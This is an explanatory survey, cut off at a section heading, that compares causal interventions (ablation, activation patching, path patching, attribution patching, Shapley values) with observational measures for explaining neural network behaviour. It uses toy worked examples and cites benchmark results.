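# Causal analysis compared with structural, correlational, informational and dynamical measures for explaining what a neural network does

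## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical parts called units. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The units' values on a given input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some task, such as labelling images or predicting the next word of a text. Because nobody chooses the weights individually, people can train a network that does its task well without knowing which of its parts produce a given output.

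Researchers who want to explain what a neural network does can study its wiring, meaning which units connect to which and with what weights. They can also record activations and outputs while the network runs normally, which gives them observed data. Or they can experiment by setting an internal value and watching what happens to the output. Experiments take more computation because each change needs its own run, so it is fair to ask what they add.

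### The claim

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues gave an influential version of the answer in *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of small simulated agents, each controlled by a network of at most eight on/off units. They identified the causes of each movement by comparing what happened with what could have happened had the units been in other states. This method takes a lot of computation, and they conceded that some of its results reflected the agents' wiring and dynamics. They defended it by arguing that causal analysis "may describe aspects of the system" that purely structural, dynamical, informational or correlational measures of observed data cannot capture.

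A structural measure summarises connections or weights without running the network. An example is the density of connections among an agent's internal units, which Juel and colleagues computed. A correlational measure quantifies how activity varies with a property of the input, or with the output, in observed data. An informational measure is a quantity in bits computed from a probability distribution over states. The best known is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A dynamical measure describes how the network's state changes over time, for example by counting the distinct transitions from one state to the next.

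Juel and colleagues had another reason for the extra effort. Their analysis treats each moment separately, so it can show that an agent made the same movement at two different times from different causes. A measure that characterises the agent as a whole does not capture this difference. The researchers were cautious about both arguments and left open when causal measures actually go beyond dynamical or informational ones.

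"Mechanistic interpretability" is a common name for research on the insides of neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to the causal mechanism, a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). In this narrow sense, the term excludes work that only correlates activations with inputs and outputs. They report that many researchers now apply it to any inspection of a model's internals and seldom mention causality.

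### A network as a causal model

The standard formal tool here is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from some of the others, and a few outside variables whose values come from beyond the model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out how a language model fits this description: the input text supplies the outside variables, the activations and outputs are the inner ones, and the network's own arithmetic provides the functions. For a small feedforward network, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the whole model in one line:

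H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two intermediate layers, and Y is the output. The value of X determines the values of the other three variables. Networks with feedback also fit this scheme if each time step has its own variables, so that the state at one step is a function of the state at the previous step. For networks that use internal randomness, McGrath and colleagues add further outside variables to represent the sources of noise.

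An intervention sets a component to a chosen value, regardless of its inputs, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. A component is any part that a researcher can change separately, such as a unit, a layer or a direction in activation space. Pearl writes this intervention as do(H = h). Formally, it replaces the component's function with a constant, which cuts the component's incoming connections and leaves the outgoing ones in place. The resulting change in some measure of the output is the component's causal effect. The choice of value matters. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, warns that setting activations to zero can create a state that no input would produce.

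Neural networks offer unusual advantages for causal research. An epidemiologist does not know the functions that relate the variables, sees only a few of those variables and can rarely intervene. With a network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know the causal model with certainty down to the individual parameter, can read every value at once, and can intervene as often as they like. But there are an enormous number of parameters, and the variables, apart from the inputs and outputs, have no obvious interpretation.

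Experiments can still be informative when the causal model is already known. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that one could in principle write out a language model as a single giant composite function, but that this description would not explain its behaviour in any specific context. Bleher notes that interventions on single units reveal a causal link to every unit downstream, and so merely reproduce the architecture. Experiments are therefore more useful for measuring how much a component changes a particular output, on which inputs, and compared with what alternative value, than for testing whether it has any influence at all.

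### Pearl's three levels

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to language models, using a model's refusal of a request as an example.

The level of **association** concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. For a network, we might ask whether activations at some layer predict refusal. A researcher can test this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If the probe succeeds, refusal is decodable at that layer, though the network may not use that information.

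At the level of **intervention**, the quantity is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x. Now the question is whether overwriting the activations at that layer makes the model refuse more or less often. If it does, then changing the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but the layer may not be the sole mechanism of refusal, since other routes to the same behaviour may exist.

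A **counterfactual** concerns a case that has already happened. Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. For a neural network, one counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it complied with.

An answer at a higher level also settles the questions at lower levels, but not the reverse. Pearl insists that passive observation cannot yield the effects of interventions, however large the dataset. Researchers do not always distinguish the levels in their writing. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be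 a habit of the field, so it is better evidence of loose language than of wrong results.

### A coin copied twice

Even in a very small network, a unit can be associated with the output although intervening on that unit doesn't change the output. Suppose the input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Units A and B each copy x, and the output Y copies A, with no connection from B to Y.

| Coin x | A | B | Y, nothing changed | Y with B set to 0 | Y with A set to 0 |
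|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the observed data B and Y always agree, so they are perfectly correlated. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is 1 bit, and observing B removes all of it. B therefore carries 1 bit of information about Y, the most that any variable could. Yet setting B to 0 does not change Y on either input, while setting A to 0 makes Y 0 on both. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | B = 0) is 0, whereas P(Y = 1 | do(B = 0)) is still one half.

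Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A powerful enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe trained on B would also succeed, but its success would not show that B affects the output.

More data would not help, because a second network, identical except that Y copies B instead of A, would produce the same records row by row. Every statistic computed from those records has the same value for both networks, even though A drives the output in one and B in the other. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2022. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it as showing that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine interventional and counterfactual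 quantities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes "almost all" precise. The exceptions, models in which data from a lower level (such as observation) determine the quantities at a higher one (such as intervention), form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being among them. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in a family of simple models with n binary variables, even infinite observational data leave an information gap that grows with the square of n.

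At least in principle, this strongly supports the claim of Juel and colleagues against measures that use only observed data. The theorem shows that observed data do not guarantee the right answer, but it does not show that they usually suggest a wrong one. In the network where Y copies B, the correlation between B and Y would have been an excellent guide. How often correlation and causal effect differ in real networks is an empirical question.

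The theorem also assumes that the investigator does not know the functions, but anyone with access to a network's weights does. Pearl notes that a complete structural model determines the answer to every counterfactual. The weights, architecture and input together therefore determine all causal effects, and structural measures can fall short only because they summarize this information. In the coin example, the wiring is enough to show that B does not affect Y, because B has no connection to Y.

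A slight change removes that advantage. Suppose Y equals 1 whenever A + 0.2 × B is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. B is now connected to the output, so a count of connections would include it along with A. But setting B to 0 or 1 still never changes Y, because A alone determines whether the sum reaches the threshold. Someone could discover this from the weights and the threshold, but only by working out what Y would be under each setting, which amounts to carrying out the intervention on paper.

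### Average effects and the cause of one event

Most reported causal effects are averages. Asiaee explicitly treats each one as an expected value over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, an experiment that swaps each of several internal values with probability 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbance. Raising the probability to 0.5 makes the test far more severe, so the two scores measure different things.

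An average can also hide what happens on individual runs. In the copied-coin network, setting A to 0 lowers Y by 1 when the coin shows 1 and changes nothing when it shows 0. The average effect is a drop of one half, which never occurs on any single run. Effects can even cancel out. If we add a second, independent coin C and let Y equal 1 exactly when A and C differ, setting A to 0 turns some outputs from 1 to 0 and equally many from 0 to 1. The average effect on Y is then zero, even though changing A would change Y on every run.

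Explaining one event is therefore a separate task, which Pearl calls finding the "causes of effects" as opposed to the "effects of causes". *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) makes the same distinction, using interventions to describe effects across a population and counterfactuals to address the individual case. The actual cause of an event consists of the particular earlier states that brought it about. In the run of the original network where the coin shows 0 and Y is 0, setting A to 0 has no effect because A is already 0. But A being 0 made Y 0, since Y would have been 1 if A had been 1.

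In medicine, such counterfactuals about individuals usually can't be tested because, as Pearl observes, no one can take the patients who received a drug and run the experiment again without it. They are easier to test in neural networks. Bleher describes counterfactual reasoning as three steps: inferring the outside conditions from what happened, changing the chosen variable, and computing the consequences. For a deterministic network, the first step is trivial because the researcher already has the input and can run it again with one value altered.

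Joshi and colleagues are less optimistic and hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable, because standard experiments alter a variable without a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the network's components, because the network is its own structural model, and rerunning it with a variable altered keeps everything else upstream exactly as it was. The objection is stronger when the claim concerns a concept such as honesty, since nobody has the equations that link the concept to the activations.

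Even a complete set of counterfactuals is not enough to identify the cause. If two components are each enough to produce the same output, removing only one does not change the output, and we need a further definition to decide whether one, both or neither counts as the cause.

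## How interventions on a network are carried out

Before running an intervention, a researcher has to choose a behaviour to study, a way to score it, a component to change and a value to change it to. The researcher then reruns the network with the new value in place and compares the scores. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

Most of the studies below use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are small feedforward networks, transform it within a position. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, where any later component can use them. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible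 next token and turns the logits into probabilities.

### The behaviour, the score and the component

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the procedure with subject-verb agreement. The original input is "The manager", which should continue with "is" rather than "are". A second input, "The managers", reverses the right answer and changes almost nothing else. The researcher runs the second input and saves the activation of the chosen component, then runs the first input with the saved activation in place of the component's own. The usual measure of the effect is the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other.

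Another much-studied task is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 117 million parameters, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that researchers believe causes a behaviour. Later studies have often used the GPT-2 small circuit as a reference answer.

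The choice of component largely determines the number of runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 individual units inside those blocks.

### The replacement value

An ablation removes a component's contribution. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the common versions. If f(x) is the component's activation on input x, then:

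- zero ablation sets f(x) to 0
- mean ablation sets f(x) to its average over a dataset
- resampling (or interchange) ablation sets f(x) to f(x̃), its activation on a different input x̃

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is often arbitrary. If a component's activation normally stays between 8 and 10, later layers were trained with a contribution of about 9, and setting it to 0 disrupts them even if the variation carries no information. Mueller therefore considers zero ablation unprincipled unless the component's default value is zero. Using the mean avoids this disruption, but the mean can be a value that no input produces. If a unit is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, its mean of 0 corresponds to neither. Resampling always inserts a value that the component has taken on some input, but the result depends on which input, so researchers average over many.

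Any ablation also does some general damage to the network. To allow for this, Li and Subramani compared the loss of accuracy from zeroing a circuit with the loss from zeroing a random set of other components of the same number and type. They counted only the difference as evidence that the circuit matters for the task. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, so zero ablation does not always give misleading results.

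### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, usually a closely matched one. Ablation tests what happens without the component's contribution, whereas patching with a matched input tests whether the component carries whatever distinguishes the two inputs. Patching takes three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The first two runs process these prompts normally, and the third processes the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that was enough to change the answer.

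The method also works outside language. Cirillo and colleagues used a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran a recording of rain while inserting activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the MLP block in the first layer raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Patching the second or third block alone also changed it, but patching any later block did not. They conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the prediction. This is true in the sense that patching any one of them can change the prediction. But the experiment used one pair of recordings and the three blocks were interchangeable, so it does not establish that the network needs any particular one.

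In most studies one of the two inputs is "clean", meaning that the model shows the behaviour on it, and the other is "corrupted", meaning that a small change has removed the behaviour. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 3.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the corrupted one. A researcher reruns the corrupted input with one head restored to its clean activation, and the logit difference rises to 2.0. The share of the behaviour restored is

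(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

This percentage depends on which score the researcher uses. A logit difference of 3.0 makes the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 2.0 makes it about 7 times as probable. If the researcher had scored the probability of the right answer, counting only these two tokens, the three runs would give 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the head would have restored about 90%. If the score had been accuracy, the head would have restored 100%, because the right answer is again more probable than the wrong one.

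The choice of corrupted input matters just as much. In the indirect object task, researchers can corrupt the prompt by swapping the two names or by using three different names so that none repeats. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred twice. Swapping the names still leaves one repeated, so it reveals little about these heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such head in GPT-2 small ranks second among 144 heads when the corrupted prompt uses three different names, but falls outside the top 26 when the names are swapped.

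### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run, as in the example above, is called denoising. The reverse, putting a corrupted value into a clean run, is called noising. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. Denoising shows whether the component's clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising shows whether the behaviour survives without that value.

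Both measure an indirect effect, the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through the component. Write x for the clean input, x′ for the corrupted one, M(x) for the component's activation on x, and Y(x, M(x′)) for the score when the network runs on x with the component set to its value on x′. Then:

- the effect from denoising is Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)
- the effect from noising is Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

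In the worked case, denoising gives 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. Suppose that noising the same head lowers the clean score only from 3.0 to 2.5, an effect of 0.5, or 12.5% of the gap between the two inputs' scores. Both numbers are correct, because the head is nearly sufficient for the behaviour but hardly necessary for it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the two directions differ by exactly an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

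interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

Here it is 3.0 − 2.0 − 2.5 − 1.0 = −2.5, and adding it to the denoising effect of 3.0 gives the noising effect of 0.5. One head in GPT-2 small shows a similar gap between the two effects. Its effect on the indirect object task is 2.575 by denoising, the largest of any head, but only 0.294 by noising, the twelfth largest.

The disagreement depends on how different the two inputs are. When the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's heads both ways on subject-verb agreement, where a single word changes between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the indirect object task with three different names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. The interaction disappears if the rest of the network responds linearly. The choice of direction therefore hardly matters for closely matched inputs, but for others a ranking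 of components makes sense only if the researcher states the direction. The name of the quantity does not reliably identify the direction, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising version, while Pearl gave that name to the denoising version in 2001.

### Total and direct effects

When a researcher patches a head, the network recomputes everything after it. The measured change is therefore the head's total effect on the output, including its effects through later components. To find out which connections matter, the researcher has to hold some later components fixed.

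Suppose A is 1 on the clean input, B copies A, and the score is Y = A + 2B, which equals 3. Setting A to 0 and letting B recompute lowers Y to 0, so the total effect of A is 3. Setting A to 0 while holding B at 1 lowers Y only to 2, so the direct effect is 1, and the remaining 2 passes through B. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) match recomputing to the total effect in causal statistics, and clamping to the controlled direct effect. In a sum like this one, the direct effect is the same whatever value B is held at. If Y were A × B, the direct effect would be 1 with B held at 1 and 0 with B held at 0.

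Path patching applies the same idea to a chosen route. To measure how head A influences the output through a later head B, the researcher runs the clean input with A set to its corrupted value and the other heads held at their clean values, and records B's output. The researcher then runs the clean input again with B set to the recorded value and everything after B recomputed. Any change in the score must come from A's influence through B. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in the indirect object task, first identifying the heads that write the answer, called Name Movers, and then the heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

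A head's effect may differ from a single measurement of this kind once an earlier head has changed. On one connection in that circuit, however, Kadu and colleagues found that the effect shifted by only 2.62% in the median run.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching becomes impractical for large networks, especially when the components of interest are single units or connections. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all components at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes slightly. If a component's activation is a in the run under study and a′ in the other run, and g is the gradient of the score at a, then

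estimated effect = g · (a′ − a)

According to Cirillo and colleagues, the method requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. It needs no additional runs or passes as the number of components grows.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the score is a², and patching changes a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. If a started at 0, the gradient would be zero, so the estimate would be zero however large the change in a.

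Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. For a², the average gradient between 1 and 2 is 3, which gives the exact answer. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) applies this to the connections between components. The standard version averages over points between the clean and corrupted inputs, typically five, so it takes about five times as much computation as plain attribution patching. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. Li and Subramani explain that it replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output's score among the components layer by layer, keeping the total the same at each layer. On the same examples, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

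Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each, they measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. This error was between 15% and 22% on the indirect object task, but between 42% and 69% on completing factual statements. The factual prompts were corrupted with a random token, which can disturb the model much more than a swapped name, so part of the difference may come from the corruption rather than the task. In GPT-2, one head is known to detect repeated names. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 components would have missed it.

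Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a changed activation. The curvature at the component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole path to the output (r = 0.04). Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term for the whole path, which requires one more backward pass. In the toy case this term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which raises the estimate from 2 to the correct 3. In one case in Google's Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. However, it can overshoot when the change in activation is large. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps then lowered the error to 18%. On factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

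Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that each component tends to have a similar error from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual statements by 75% to 79%, which is encouraging because the second-order term helps so little on those statements. They project that the computation saved would make up for the extra measurements within a few thousand prompts.

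The approximation can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but exact patching found a negative effect. It therefore seems wise to use gradient scores only to shortlist components and to confirm the shortlist by exact patching, although this will still miss any component that the scores wrongly excluded.

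### States the network never reaches by itself

A more basic objection is that a patch, even an exact one, may put the network in a combination of states that never occurs on any real input. Its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric argument to show how easily an intervention can produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first unit's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. If researchers patch enough pairs, the same thing happens with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also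 measured three common kinds of intervention in real models, and in each the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

Such a divergence may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation by weights W, adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged. The divergence is more worrying when the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the intervention could then produce the predicted answer through a mechanism unrelated to the model's usual one.

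In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test for this by planting such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units stayed at zero on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but the units could activate when an intervention pushed activations beyond their usual range. They switched the pathways off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

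One safeguard is to check how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations more than two standard deviations away and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a genuine cause would also produce a large effect. Liu and Chen's results cast further doubt on checking distance. On a task about gendered pronouns, successes that relied on planted pathways tended to lie closer to the natural activations than genuine successes did. Two common distance measures did worse than guessing at picking these out, and the measure that *reward-lens* uses did better in some models and worse than guessing in others.

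Liu and Chen got better results by intervening on units later in the network. They forced these units back into the range they occupy on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

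They then applied the test to the original models, with nothing planted. At most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds relied on units outside their normal range, and none did when the patch replaced the whole activation at a position. This is reassuring about ordinary activation patching, but the test catches at most 2.6% of the cases that involve only abnormal combinations.

Interventions designed by an optimiser give more reason to worry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a transformation to find directions in activation space that, when swapped between inputs, change the output as a hypothesis predicts. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes went through planted pathways when those pathways could push units out of range. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate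 fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues propose a similar remedy, an extra training term that pulls altered activations towards natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this term reduced the divergence from natural activations without loss of accuracy, but the remaining divergence may still be harmful.

### How the methods rank

The largest comparison of these methods comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method scores the connections in a network, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-scoring ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of all connections. To test a circuit, it patches everything outside with values from a corrupted input and checks how much of the original behaviour remains:

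faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything patched) / (score of full model − score with everything patched)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The summary measure is the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit. For this model, it scores each method on how well it separates the circuit's connections from the rest. Higher is better, and guessing should score 0.5.

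| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
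| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The three columns on the right give distances for the indirect object task. EAP-IG over inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. The learned mask comes from training a filter to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's behaviour.

Exact patching was the best method for GPT-2 small but did poorly elsewhere, and on the known circuit it was worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. An approximation can therefore produce a better circuit than exact patching does.

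Results from information flow routes help show whether interventions are needed, because this method changes nothing in the network. It scores a connection by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input. On the known circuit it equalled EAP-IG over inputs, but on the indirect object task in real models it ranged from moderately better than random to worse. The comparison is slightly biased, because faithfulness is itself tested by patching, which favours methods that use the same kind of patch. Attribution patching shows the same bias. On GPT-2 small, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.03 with values from corrupted inputs and 0.29 with mean values. On the known circuit, however, where higher scores are better, mean values did slightly better, 0.78 against 0.73. Even so, information flow routes ranked connections no better than chance in Llama-3.1, so the method is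 a poor guide to what patching those connections would do.

Scores also depend on how strict the test is. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, while others keep only the connections that the method selected. Makou and colleagues found that the more lenient approach, keeping every outgoing connection, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition on the same benchmark, in which entrants improved on earlier results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

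In the benchmark's second part, methods must locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A method succeeds when swapping that variable between inputs changes the answer as predicted. DAS did best overall. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many features, most of them inactive, did no better than the network's own units. Liu and Chen's experiments are a reason for some caution about the DAS result, because a correct answer counts as a success under this score whichever pathway produced it.

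## Causes that changing one component at a time misses

Suppose that two units in a network, A and B, feed into an OR gate, so the output Y is 1 when at least one of them is on. If both are on, setting only A to 0 leaves Y at 1 because B is still on, and setting only B to 0 leaves Y at 1 because A is still on. Setting both to 0 changes Y to 0. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would measure zero effect for each and might conclude that neither matters.

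Overdetermination occurs when several components are each enough to produce the same output. Ablation and patching studies can miss these causes because they usually score components individually.

### Dividing the credit

One remedy is to measure a component's effect in many different states of the network and average the results. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, does this. Let v(S) be the output measure when the components in the set S are intact and all others are ablated. Start with everything ablated and restore the n components one by one in some order. Each component receives credit for the change that its own restoration produces, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all n! possible orders:

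φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over the orders, and Sᵢ is the set of components restored before i. The OR gate has only two orders:

| Order of restoration | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The values always add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one, and a component that never changes anything receives zero. (The actual causation formalism, which a later section explains, treats the OR gate by a different rule.)

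The Shapley value can also rank components that single ablations leave tied. Let Y be 1 if A is on or if B and C are both on, and suppose all three are on. No single ablation changes Y. But if the components are turned on one at a time, starting with all three off, A changes Y from 0 to 1 in four of the six possible orders, while B and C each do so in one. A therefore has a Shapley value of 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

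However, the Shapley value does not show how components combine. In an AND gate with both inputs on, removing either one changes the output, yet each input receives 1/2, as in the OR gate. Telling the two gates apart requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. Removing both inputs changes the output by 1 in each case, but the single effects add up to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate.

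### Redundant causes and backups

Mueller traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The breaking then depends on neither rock, though it would be odd to conclude that neither broke the bottle.

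Units in a neural network rarely form exact OR gates, but a unit whose response levels off can behave almost like one. Suppose a unit's activation is σ(6(A₁ + A₂) − 3), where each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on) and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The activation is 0.9999 with both inputs on, 0.953 with one on and 0.047 with neither. Starting with both on, ablating one input lowers the activation by about 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.95. Mueller therefore argues that the problem is not limited to all-or-nothing causes. Effects in networks are continuous, but researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.1 would exclude both inputs.

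Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the components missed by changing one at a time would not be random, and leaving them out would bias the resulting picture. This argument responds to another defense of the method, which is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable.

It is unclear how often changing one component at a time misses causes. Researchers can prune or compress trained networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common. But in 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so each component still has a measurable effect of its own.

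There is better evidence for a related situation called preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Similarly, ablating a backup component in a network has no effect until the component it backs up has been removed.

Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. If both inputs to an OR gate, A and B, are off, turning on either one changes the output. Denoising works this way, but it misses the inputs to an AND gate. If both are off, turning on only one changes nothing, so researchers need to test both directions.

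*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a small construction in which patching and ablation lead to opposite conclusions. In the two-component case, the components add their contributions to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. On the input under study each contributes −0.5, for a total of −1. On a matched input each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Patching either component from the matched input gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reverses the answer, but zeroing either one gives −0.5, which does not. Each component would therefore look decisive when patched alone and dispensable when ablated alone. This happens because patching changes the score by the difference between a component's two contributions, here 1.5, while ablation changes it only by the size of the component's contribution on the current input, here 0.5. Khemais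 found both results at one site in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

### Self-repair

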